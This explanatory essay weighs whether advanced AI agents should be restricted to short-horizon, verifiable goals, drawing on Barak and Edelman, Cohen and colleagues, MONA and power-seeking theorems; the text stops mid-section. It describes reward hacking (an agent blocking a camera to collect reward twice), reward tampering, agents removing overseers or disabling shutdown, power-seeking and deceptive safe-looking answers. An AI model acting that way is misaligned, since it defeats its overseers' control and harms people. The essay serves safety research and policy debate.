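# Should advanced AI agents be limited to short-horizon, verifiable goals?

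## What "short-horizon" and "verifiable" mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal, often with no human help between steps. The people who deploy it can give it goals that differ widely in how long they take and how easily the results can be checked. An agent told to "write software that meets this specification" might finish in hours or days, and the customer can then test the program. If the goal is to "maximise our company's value over ten years", nobody can say with much confidence before the ten years are up whether a given decision helped. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman use a nearly identical pair of examples in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* to distinguish short-term goals from long-term ones.

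Some researchers think advanced agents should only be given goals like the software job, but their reasons conflict. Some think that neither people nor machines can foresee distant consequences well enough to make long-term planning worthwhile. Others fear that an AI might foresee those consequences better than its overseers do, and plan around their oversight. Critics of any limit reply that many of the results people care about take years to appear.

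The dispute is hard to follow partly because "long-horizon" has several meanings. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, complain that the field mixes up long tasks, long context (how much text a model can take in at once) and long-term memory. Those distinctions are useful to engineers, but an argument about whether to limit agents needs different ones.

### Four horizons

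- The *task horizon* is how long a job is, usually in the time a skilled person would need for it.
- The *optimisation horizon* is how far after an action its consequences still count when training, or the agent's own search, selects that action.
- The *goal horizon* is how distant in time the outcomes are that the system itself is trying to bring about.
- The *forecast horizon* is how far ahead predictions still beat a simple baseline, such as the historical average.

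Task horizon is the length of a task, regardless of who does it. Chen and colleagues count it in steps. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) count it in human working time and report the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A longer horizon on this measure is not evidence that a model has longer-horizon goals. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the measure tracks behaviour on benchmark tasks and does not define a goal.

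Barak and Edelman use a working definition of a goal: an agent has goal X if the simplest explanation of its past actions is that it was attempting X. This avoids the objection, which some people raise, that only the operator of software has goals, not the software itself. The definition is enough for predicting what a system will do, and it makes no claim about inner experience. It does not yet provide a way to measure goals, though, and *Math for AI safety* lists a mathematical definition of "goal" among the things the field still lacks.

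The forecast horizon depends on the predictor and on the subject. Barak and Edelman describe forecast error as growing with time until it levels off at the error of a rule of thumb. Detailed weather models, for example, outperform a rule of thumb for days to weeks ahead.

### Reward and the discount factor

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, a scoring process returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. Usually the algorithm looks past the next reward and aims at a discounted sum:

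G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current action and r₁ the reward one step later. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's weight once for each step into the future. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight with γ at 0.99, and about 0.003% with γ at 0.9. With γ at 0, only r₀ counts. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this case myopic optimisation. In myopic training, an action gets no credit for rewards from later steps.

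Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending whenever the agent receives a reward or a response it could react to. A step therefore has no fixed duration, and may be a single word or an entire computer program. To interpret an optimisation horizon of "one step", we need to know how big the step is.

An AI system can also look ahead while it is running, not just during training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) contrasts a chess program that searches through a tree of possible moves with a neural network that proposes a move instantly. The network also plans, in a sense, but training has already built the planning into its immediate response.

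### How the horizons come apart

Next-word prediction has about the shortest optimisation horizon possible. Training scores each prediction on a single word (strictly a token, often a fragment of a word), yet the model can write pages of coherent text. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a post about *MONA*, explain that the model imitates short patterns from text by people who were planning ahead when they wrote it. The horizon is also slightly longer than one word, because training with the standard architecture rewards internal work that helps with later words. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes this in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training.

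A long task can serve a goal that ends when the work is delivered. An agent may spend three days and thousands of actions repairing a program, and aim at nothing beyond the repaired program. A short task can also serve a distant goal, as when someone spends an afternoon choosing a pension fund for a retirement decades away.

The gap between optimisation horizon and goal horizon causes the most trouble. Carlsmith imagines a developer who rewards a model for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. The model might learn to want coins within ten minutes, or as many coins as possible over all time. Both goals could earn the same reward, in which case the reward alone would not favour either. He compares this with evolution, which has run for only a few billion years but has produced some people who plan for the next trillion.

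A developer might also create this gap on purpose. Carlsmith gives the example of a company that immediately rewards a model for actions that look likely to raise long-term profit. If the supervisors judge well enough, the best-scoring model may be one that pursues long-term profit, even though the company never waited for the profit to arrive before giving a reward.

A goal can also be further in the future than anyone can forecast. If predictions about a market are reliable for only one year, an agent with a ten-year target is mostly guessing about the remaining nine.

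### Three ways of checking work

A program can check whether software passes a set of tests or whether a sum is correct. These checks take so little computing that they can be repeated millions of times, which makes them attractive for training.

A person can inspect the product, as when an editor reads a report or an engineer checks drawings. Inspection can also cover some long-run properties. Barak and Edelman observe that a bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers test the design for stability before anyone builds it. They can do this because engineering has well-established measures of what makes a bridge last, while corporate strategy has no comparable measures.

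The remaining option is to wait and see what happens. Ought, a research organisation that set out to build AI tools for reasoning, lists multi-decade forecasting and government policy among the tasks that need this approach, and describes gathering outcome data for them as somewhere between expensive and impossible. In practice developers rarely wait. According to *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), developers who want a model to promote human flourishing instead train it on quick substitutes such as engagement or perceived helpfulness, and the model gets good at those substitutes.

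A goal is verifiable if a program or a person can check whether it has been achieved when the work is delivered, without waiting for long-run effects. This doesn't depend on how long the work takes. A proof that takes ten years to find may take a computer a minute to check, while a forecast for 2050 takes an hour to write but nobody can score it before 2050.

Simulation can make some long-horizon goals quick to verify. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), agents run a simulated company with instructions to maximise its cash balance, normally over 500 simulated days, and a program can check the result as soon as the run ends. But the score only measures performance in the simulator, and a real market may behave differently. Short-horizon goals can also be hard. When the researchers cut the period to 50 days, no model they tested finished with more cash than it started with.

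Checking only the finished product can also miss what the agent did along the way. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, warns that an agent may take needless risks while completing a task, and that ordinary success measures will not penalise it for them.

### Outcomes, process and gaming the score

An agent can be trained with outcome-based or process-based feedback. Outcome-based feedback rewards an agent for the results of its actions. Process-based feedback rewards each step by how good it looks to an overseer (the person, or the system acting for people, that judges the work) before anyone knows the results. Ought illustrates both with a business adviser, which fits the ten-year company goal. The outcome-based adviser learns from business returns which decisions looked good in hindsight. The process-based adviser learns to imitate decisions that look good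 beforehand to a human supervisor, who evaluates them with the help of AI tools.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on school arithmetic. One model learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another learned from worked solutions written by people. Their final answers were wrong at similar rates, 23.5% and 22.3% respectively. But among the problems with correct answers, the outcome-trained model made reasoning mistakes in 19.8%, compared with 11.4% for the other model. In one case, the outcome-trained model used the false claim that there are two days in a day to reach the right number of face masks.

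The reasoning figures are noisy. They change a lot depending on whether one rater or both must spot the mistake, and the plausible ranges overlap. Arithmetic is also a mild test, because bad steps seldom help produce a correct answer. Uesato and colleagues expect a wider gap where bad behaviour is rewarded, for instance where manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction.

Process-based feedback does not by itself make training myopic. Even if an overseer scores every step, the algorithm can still pass reward from later steps back to earlier ones. The discussion under the post by Farquhar and colleagues treats the choice of what the reward depends on as largely separate from the choice of how far back to pass it.

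Both limits respond to a worry about reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step reward hacking, such as a chatbot telling a user what the user wants to hear, from multi-step reward hacking, which needs at least two actions that work only in combination. For example, an agent in a toy grid world pushes a block in front of the camera that monitors its work, then collects the reward twice.

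Longer optimisation horizons leave more room for such sequences. They also make it more attractive to pursue instrumental goals, such as money, access or staying in operation, which help with many other goals. A large budget is much more useful to an agent with ten years to raise a company's value than to one with a bug to fix by Friday. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah therefore expect rewards for long-run outcomes to strengthen the pull of instrumental goals. This argument is about incentives, and experiments are needed to measure how strongly real systems respond to them.

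### Where a limit can fall

More precisely, the question is whether people should restrict advanced agents to goals that are due soon and that someone can check when the work is delivered, and if so, what exactly the restriction should apply to.

The limit could apply to the tasks people assign. A company would give an agent the software job and leave the ten-year strategy to its managers. Barak and Edelman lean toward this view because they expect an AI's advantage over people to fade as the horizon lengthens, so systems restricted to short horizons would provide most of the benefit. But a rule about assigned tasks doesn't cover goals an agent gets in other ways. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents set out to hack Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and according to *Math for AI safety*, the goal came from another AI agent, not from a human.

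Limiting an agent's training signal does not limit the length of its tasks. Farquhar and colleagues would let agents take on long tasks but train each step without the reward from later steps, so that any foresight the agents learn in training comes from an overseer's approval of each step.

A limit can also apply to the goals the system actually ends up with. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith argues that developers need not build AIs whose long-term consequentialist motivations people would be happy to see optimised extremely hard. A consequentialist objective scores only outcomes, not the actions that produced them. Carlsmith's position leaves room for capable systems that care about less distant things. A limit on goals is also the hardest to verify, because a developer can read a task list or set γ to zero but cannot yet inspect a model to see how far into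 the future its goals extend.

Finally, the law could restrict what anyone may build. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that long-term planning agents, which plan over long periods to achieve a goal, have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. They argue that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable ones, because tests would probably fail to reveal this incentive. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) accepts much of that concern but proposes basing regulation on the extent of an agent's autonomous operations.

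Opponents of a limit think short horizons are part of the problem. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) criticizes current training for evaluating isolated outputs, and calls for training signals that track people's interactions with AI over months and years. This proposal is compatible with some of the limits above, since a developer could track effects on users for years and still assign the AI only short tasks. It conflicts much more directly with a ban on using delayed outcomes in the training signal.

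## The case for a limit because nobody can see far ahead

Barak and Edelman wrote their 2022 essay to answer people who fear that AI systems will escape human control and take over the world. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and at least parts of science. But they argue that extra intelligence helps less and less as decisions reach further into the future, so an AI that plans for decades would have no decisive advantage over people who use AI for shorter tasks. They conclude that developers should put more effort into systems restricted to short horizons. They describe these claims as more likely true than false.

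### What a takeover would require

According to Barak and Edelman, AI could take over only if both of these hypotheses are true:

- There will be a powerful AI that has long-term goals.
- In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

A "powerful" AI is one that far outperforms all of today's people in many fields. A goal is "long-term" if it needs planning on roughly the scale of a world takeover, which involves a lot of time, complexity and other agents. This definition is broader than the goal horizon, which measures only time. Winning a game of chess and picking shares to maximise next week's return are short-term goals. Raising a country's GDP over a generation is a long-term one. Systems with short-term goals can still act in the world, for instance by driving cars or making trades.

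A commenter on the essay objected that scientists don't belong on the short-term side. The mathematician Richard Hamilton had outlined a route to the Poincaré conjecture, and nobody could be sure the outline was useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. But other mathematicians could check the finished proof without waiting to see what came of it, and this is the property Barak and Edelman care about most.

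Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that someone will build a powerful AI with long-term goals, but they doubt that only such AIs will be powerful. The takeover story has to assume this, because the AI would have to defeat the people of the future, who will have AI tools of their own. Being far better than any unaided person at breaking into computers is not much of an advantage if the defenders have a short-term AI that is equally good at finding and closing security holes. The relevant contest is therefore between a long-term AI and people assisted by short-term AI. They compare it to competition between two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI.

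This comparison doesn't settle the matter, because a human partner can stop being useful. Teams of people and chess programs used to beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and they presume that the human would now add nothing. The defenders' tools also have to keep working for the defenders, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubts, partly because he thinks training on short tasks can produce long-term goals. The human executive is worth keeping only if company strategy differs from chess in some important way, and Barak and Edelman say it does because the real world is much harder to predict.

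### Why skill might matter less at long range

Once forecasts do no better than a rule of thumb, extra skill stops helping, because applying a rule of thumb takes little skill. Barak and Edelman cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions that simple rules can answer and questions so unpredictable that no method beats guessing, and to work on those in between, where effort improves the forecast.

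Suppose one forecaster loses 10% of her remaining accuracy with each extra year and another loses 20%. At one year they retain 90% and 80% of their initial accuracy, a gap of 10 percentage points. The gap peaks at about 27 points at six or seven years, then narrows to 11 points at 20 years and 1.5 points at 40. The better forecaster's advantage eventually disappears, but on these made-up numbers it is as large at 20 years as at one. How soon it disappears in practice depends on the subject, and we can't work that out from the general argument.

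Barak and Edelman also give a reason why long-term skill is hard to train. If an agent receives a reward only after H steps, and each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end, the agent reaches the reward with probability (1 − p)^H. If p is 1%, it gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about 0.004% of the time. AlphaZero could cope with this because chess has few legal moves and the program could return to an earlier position and try something else, but a company can't go back and redo a year.

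The formula describes the worst case, in which the agent learns nothing until the end and can't recover from a mistake. Developers can reward intermediate progress or use simulators that allow a restart. When the essay came out, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games, but developers now use it to train many agents. The difficulty remains for goals that take years in the real world, but it is a practical one and could shrink.

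### Taking short-term parts out of long-term systems

Even if long-term training produces the most capable systems, Barak and Edelman suggest that researchers could extract modules from them that are just as powerful in the key domains but have only short-term goals. They point to early work that finds useful internal representations in neural networks, and to Stockfish, a chess program that borrowed ideas from AlphaZero. Stockfish relies partly on handwritten features and was not trained by reinforcement learning, but by 2022 it was beating programs that were.

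A sceptic could fairly say that this example is not a precedent for extraction. By the essay's own definitions, winning a chess game is a short-term goal, so AlphaZero and Stockfish both had short-term goals all along. Stockfish's developers also adapted ideas from AlphaZero instead of removing a working part from it. The example shows that one system's methods can be used in another, but not that anyone can separate a system's abilities from its long-term goals.

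A better argument comes from computer science, where checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Physicists took decades to arrive at quantum mechanics, and undergraduates now learn it in a few terms. An AI might likewise find a strategy that no person could find, then explain it well enough for a person or a simpler program to check. People could then use the strategy without handing control to the system that found it. This only works for strategies that have a manageable explanation.

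### The AI adviser and the AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman build their main thought experiment around that condition. In the adviser model, an AI simulates the effects of decisions and makes suggestions, while people decide. The AI has to explain how each suggestion would improve something people can interpret, such as revenue or market share. For example, it might recommend selling a product at a loss at first to win customers. Managers can follow that reasoning and see within months whether customers are arriving.

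In the chief executive model, the AI picks a whole long-term strategy. Not every step makes measurable progress, no short analysis explains why the strategy is good, and the company benefits only if it follows the strategy to the end. Similarly, a chess program may sacrifice its queen because it has an answer to every reply, and to every reply after that, and the only full explanation could be an enormous tree of moves. A company with such an AI as its executive would have to follow it blindly.

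In a later discussion of the essay, Barak made the distinction more exact. A strategy is purely long-term if it cannot be explained by progress on any combination of measures that people can evaluate in the short term and that may correlate with long-term success. An AI adviser could deliver every other kind of strategy, so an AI executive would be worth having only for the purely long-term ones.

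Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies pay off outside games. A plan with many branches depends on many predictions. If it needs 20 separate predictions to come true, each with a 90% chance, it succeeds about 12% of the time. Barak and Edelman also doubt that a sensible board would trust an AI executive blindly when people can't agree on how well human executives have done. They cite Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, as a case that is still hard to judge.

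But a long-term goal doesn't require a fixed long-term plan. An executive with a ten-year target can revise the plan every month as new information arrives, so the company can survive even if most of the 20 predictions turn out to be wrong. The thought experiment is a good argument against elaborate plans that someone has to trust from start to finish, but a weaker one against an agent that keeps a distant goal and adjusts its plan as it goes.

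Barak and Edelman also consider the possibility of an AI with superhuman intuition that makes excellent long-term decisions it can't explain. They can't rule it out, though they saw nothing like it in the successes of deep learning up to 2022. They think the gut feelings of great executives are often about which measure matters most, such as whether to put market share ahead of this year's profit. People could make that choice themselves and leave the rest to short-term AI.

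### Test scores of Swedish executives

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leading a company or country, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of cognitive test scores, about three standard deviations above average. Their evidence that leaders don't comes from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which linked military test results to later careers. The Swedish military tested about 90% of the men born between 1951 and 1980, mostly at age 18. The cognitive test included problem solving and verbal, numerical and spatial ability. Psychologists also interviewed the men who did at least moderately well and gave them a leadership score based on traits such as social maturity and emotional stability. Both scores run from 1 to 9, and a point is worth about half a standard deviation.

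| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 |

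Executives of larger companies score about 0.85 standard deviations above average in cognitive skill, well short of three, and doctors outscore them. Barak and Edelman conclude that jobs with a medium time horizon, such as medicine, law and engineering, demand more cognitive skill than running a company or a country, even though executives earn more.

That conclusion depends on which executives we look at. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2015) uses the same military tests for 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom became chief executives. Executives averaged 7.2 on the cognitive test at companies with assets above 10 billion kronor (about $1.2 billion), and 6.0 at companies with assets below 100 million kronor. Engineers averaged 7.1, lawyers 6.7 and doctors 7.5. So executives at the largest companies do as well as engineers, Barak and Edelman's standard example of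 people with short-term goals. We can't tell from these figures whether able executives make companies grow or large companies attract them.

The point about the top 0.1% holds up better. Adams and colleagues found that the median executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, and that only 17% of these executives were in the top 4%. For each of these executives, they also counted over a hundred managers who had a better mix of traits than the median executive but never ran a large company in the seven years of the study. Companies evidently don't compete very hard for people with high cognitive test scores.

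It doesn't follow that ability has little effect on performance. Companies select for several qualities at once, which lowers the average on each. The leadership scores, which Barak and Edelman leave out of their table, suggest how this happens. Executives of the larger companies average higher on leadership than any other group in the table. When Adams and colleagues estimated how strongly each trait predicted becoming an executive, non-cognitive ability had a weight of 58%, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. An extra centimetre of height predicted about as much as 0.9 IQ points.

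An example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose performance is the sum of four unrelated and equally important traits, one of which is cognitive ability, and companies hire people whose total is three standard deviations above average. These people will average only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on each trait, because the spread of the sum grows with the square root of the number of traits. We should therefore expect their average cognitive ability score to be moderate, even though an extra point of cognitive ability improves performance by the same amount for everyone, including the people at the top.

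Barak and Edelman anticipate part of this. They admit that companies might do better with cleverer executives, but find it implausible that companies would pay so much and keep hiring the wrong people. In the discussion that followed, Barak also argued that leaders succeed when their talents suit the situation, as when Steve Jobs built Apple into a giant but failed with NeXT. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of AI alignment, replied that a mathematician can prove a brilliant theorem in one field and get nowhere in another, and that this isn't evidence that mathematical talent doesn't matter.

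To measure the return to ability, we would need to know how much better a company does when a more able person runs it. Adams and colleagues cite research that finds lasting differences in how individual executives affect company performance. They also cite a model by the economists Gabaix and Landier in which a company that hires a much more highly ranked executive improves only slightly. Neither result isolates the ability to plan far ahead, and both cover only the human range of ability. The Swedish scores are weak evidence about how an AI far outside that range would perform.

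### Growth, chaos and simple rules

Kosoy objected mainly to the use of chaos. In many chaotic systems, small measurement errors grow until the starting point no longer helps to predict anything beyond a stationary distribution, which is a fixed set of long-run frequencies. For example, we can't use today's weather observations to predict whether it will rain on a given day next year, but we can still use the climate to predict how often it rains at that time of year. Kosoy pointed out that this result applies to systems that stay within bounds. Resources and technology have no upper limit on the scale that matters here. Economic output has kept growing for a long time and hasn't settled into a stationary distribution, so she sees plenty of room for an AI to plan better than people over long periods.

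Barak replied that the future has a predictable part and a chaotic part. The predictable part keeps changing, as economic growth does, and a fairly simple rule can predict it about as well as anything can. The chaotic part amounts to noise in the long run. Complex rules tend to be more sensitive to noise than simple ones, so over long periods the simple rule achieves most of the accuracy that is possible. Kosoy was not persuaded and asked for a more rigorous argument. In her view, many processes run at once on different timescales, and the slow ones respond to where the fast ones settle. A planner could start from the slow processes and work backwards to what needs doing now.

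Barak's reply would be a good one if the task were only to predict growth, because a long-run trend line is hard to beat. But an agent also aims to affect who benefits from the growth, and the stakes grow with the economy. This can make a small edge in foresight worth having for much longer. If the amount at stake for the two imaginary forecasters rises by 10% a year, the value of the better forecaster's advantage peaks at about 22 years instead of six or seven.

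Barak's reply does imply that if a firm's best long-run strategy is simple, such as reinvesting profits and funding research, people can follow it too. The winning firm would be the one that carries out each step better, and people with short-term AI might do that as well as anyone.

Kosoy doubted this too, because she thinks even short-term goals can be hard to specify. To prove that a program is secure, someone has to write down what "secure" means for it, which would take a colossal effort for most real software. The proof also fails if an attacker exploits a hardware flaw that its assumptions ignored. Barak answered that defenders don't need proofs. Attackers and defenders already race each other to find flaws, and he expects the race to continue with AI on both sides and no clear shift in the balance.

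### From poor foresight to a limit

Even if Barak and Edelman are right that neither humans nor machines can see far ahead, that alone doesn't justify a limit on goals, because a good long-term planner would already allow for its own ignorance.

Say an agent is choosing between plans A and B, and it forecasts that A will earn £100 million more in ten years' time but £20 million less next year. How seriously should it take the ten-year figure? In the simplest case, the forecast is the true difference plus an unrelated error, both follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the agent should multiply the forecast by

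w = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s² is the variance of the true differences between such plans and e² is the variance of the forecasting errors. If e² is nine times s², w is 0.1. The agent then counts the £100 million as £10 million and chooses B, just as it would if it cared only about next year. As forecasts get worse, w approaches zero and the distant future has less and less effect on the decision.

An agent that makes this correction is well calibrated, and a limit wouldn't improve its choices. A limit could make them worse, since some distant events are easy to foresee. A loan repayment due in ten years is far more predictable than next week's share prices, but a limit would make the agent ignore the loan and still let it gamble on the shares.

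Philosophers have had a similar argument about people. James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that we can foresee only a tiny fraction of our actions' effects, because even trivial acts can change which people are later born. He took this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. Hilary Greaves defended a reply for the simple cases in *Cluelessness* (2016). Helping someone across a road might lead to a disaster centuries later, but so might not helping, and we have no reason to think one more likely than the other. The unforeseeable effects therefore cancel out in expectation, and we can base our decision on the effects we foresee. The calibrated agent treats the distant future the same way.

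Greaves thinks other cases are harder. A donation that saves children's lives also affects the size of the future population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. These considerations don't cancel, and nobody knows how to weigh them. An agent told to optimise the long run would still have to put a number on them, and a small change in that number could reverse its decision. Its overseers would have no good way to check the number. This is a better reason for a limit than ignorance alone, because calibration doesn't help when nobody can say what the calibrated answer is.

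Overconfidence is another reason for a limit. An agent that believed the £100 million forecast would choose plan A and give up £20 million for a gain that is mostly forecasting error. An agent is more likely to make this mistake when it picks the best-looking of many uncertain plans. Whether a limit is the right remedy depends on how overconfident the agent is and whether its developers could correct the overconfidence directly.

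The objective might be faulty too. If a company tells an agent to maximise its reported value in ten years, the agent may be unable to predict the market but able to predict what would happen if it controlled the reports. Good calibration would then make the problem worse, because the agent would recognise this difference and put its effort into controlling the reports.

Barak and Edelman argue for short-term systems without relying on any of these premises. They claim that people would lose little by using such systems and would avoid some risk. Poor foresight supports the first claim, but the second needs separate support. Poor foresight even counts somewhat against the second, because an AI that can't plan far ahead is also less able to carry out a long-term plot.

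An agent with a ten-year goal could still do harm even if it were very bad at predicting markets and elections. It could pursue instrumental goals such as money and access, because it doesn't need a detailed forecast to see that they will be useful.

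## The case for a limit because an AI may plan better than people

In their 2024 *Science* article, Cohen and colleagues also want to keep advanced AI away from long-term goals, but their concern is agents that plan over long periods far better than people do. If Barak and Edelman are right about the limits of foresight, such agents would have little advantage over people with short-term tools. Cohen and colleagues expect the advantage to be large, and they expect the agents to use it to foresee and prevent their overseers' attempts to stop them.

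### Why a reward-maximiser would remove its overseers

Reward reaches an agent through a physical process, such as a person typing a score or a program reading a sensor, and a computer stores the number. Suppose the agent with the ten-year company goal receives as its reward the company value that the accounts department reports each quarter. The agent's experience fits equally well with the reward depending on the company's actual value or on the number in the report. A capable agent can find out which is true by altering a report and seeing what happens to its reward.

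Cohen worked out the conditions for this with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. He explained them in a 2024 podcast interview with the Center for AI Policy. The argument applies to an agent if:

- It forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do.
- It gathers information whenever the information is worth more than it costs.
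- It doesn't rule out in advance that tampering with the source of its reward would pay.
- It can experiment with its own inputs without extreme cost.
- Some course of action open to it would succeed in taking control of human infrastructure.

Such an agent would probably take control and set its reward to the maximum. Its main incentive would then be to make an interruption less likely. Cohen doesn't expect it to stop, because the chance of an interruption never reaches zero and the agent can always reduce it a little by using more energy. He thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

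An agent with a longer horizon has much more to gain from preventing an interruption. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of reward per step, and its overseers have a 1% chance of switching it off before each step. Over 10 steps it can expect 9.5 units, so disabling the switch would gain it only about half a unit. Over 1,000 steps it can expect 99 units, and disabling the switch would gain it about 900.

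Cohen admits that the third condition is much less plausible for people, many of whom would refuse to enter a machine that fed them pleasant experiences. He says nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. That leaves open whether some ways of training an AI would produce the same reluctance.

### How a short horizon changes the incentive

The same reasoning applies to acquiring resources. Suppose an agent can pay 10 units of reward now for some servers that will yield 1 unit at every later step. Without discounting, it gains from the purchase only if more than 10 steps remain. Over an endless future with discount factor γ, the servers are worth

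γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ)

The servers are worth more than 10 to the agent only if γ is above 10/11, or about 0.909. An agent with a γ of 0.9 values them at 9 and does not buy them, while an agent with a γ of 0.95 values them at 19 and does.

If the price drops to 0.5, one remaining step is enough to justify the purchase. With an infinite horizon, any γ above 1/3 justifies it (the threshold for a price c is c/(1 + c)). A short horizon therefore weakens the incentive but does not remove it.

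More capable agents may need fewer steps to acquire a resource. Breaking into a computer might take a weak agent thousands of attempts and a strong one only a few, so a horizon that was short enough for last year's agent could be too long for this year's. With the discount factor γ set to 0, the agent gives no weight to later steps, but even this doesn't help if one step is long enough for the agent to acquire the resource and use it.

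A short horizon can also make an agent more reckless, because an agent near the end of its horizon has little future to lose. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) models agents that may run out of resources and finds that they can be risk-seeking over short horizons and become risk-neutral or risk-averse as the horizon grows.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

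The server example covers one agent and one purchase. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked whether most goals favour this kind of behaviour. They used Markov decision processes, which are models made up of states, actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. The power of a state s is then

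POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the largest discounted total reward that an agent can expect from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The average is over many possible reward functions. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can stay put or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, since the better of two random draws averages 2/3.

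An agent that has been switched off for good can't reach any other state. Suppose an agent can either be off for good or settle in any of 99 other states, and only its long-run average reward matters. It will choose the state with the highest reward. Turner and colleagues take a reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. Being off has the highest reward in only 1% of the shuffles, so the agent avoids it in the other 99%. They make the same point with Pac-Man. Dying leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring.

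This result applies when γ is 1, where the agent considers only the long-run average. When γ is 0, the agent compares only the states it could be in next. If switching off leads to one state and staying on leads to another, each is best in half of the shuffles, and the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears.

Turner and colleagues also prove a theorem that covers every discount factor, but it requires the options that follow one action to include an exact copy of the options that follow the other, a strict symmetry that they admit is hard to satisfy. They only conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. So the theorems give some support to the idea that a shorter horizon helps, but we can't use them to predict how strongly an agent with a horizon of a week or a year would resist being switched off.

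The theorems also assume an optimal agent that can see the full state of a finite world. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes the optimality assumption by extending the results to many other decision procedures that someone can redirect from one outcome to another. The bigger remaining problem is that most shuffled reward functions are ones no developer would choose, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good one.

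### Useful power and catastrophic power

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that this doesn't show that agents would pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

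In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would do this if given the same goal. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad thinks that examples of agents badly misreading their goals mostly involve very simple systems, and that a model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make such mistakes.

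GPT-4o's answer shows that a model can give the right reasons. But it is weak evidence of how an agent would act after heavy training to maximise reward, particularly because a dangerous agent trying to look safe would give the same answer.

Thorstad's objection is stronger against the assumption that an agent has only one goal. Cohen's reward-maximiser by definition cares only about its reward, but an agent with a mixture of values might decline to take power that it could use. The disagreement is therefore largely about which kind of agent developers will build.

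*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between the two. In many situations, none of an agent's options clearly offers more power than the others, so knowing that power is useful barely helps us predict what the agent will do. It helps more if the agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which is the situation that worries Cohen.

### How much information a safe objective needs

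Developers could try to specify an objective so well that an agent could pursue it single-mindedly without causing harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much information this would take.

In their model, a designer's true preferences give every outcome a score between −1 and 1. The designer can't write down all of these scores, so the agent works from a proxy, a consequentialist objective based on limited information about those scores. The agent learns how the world works and chooses the plan with the highest expected proxy score.

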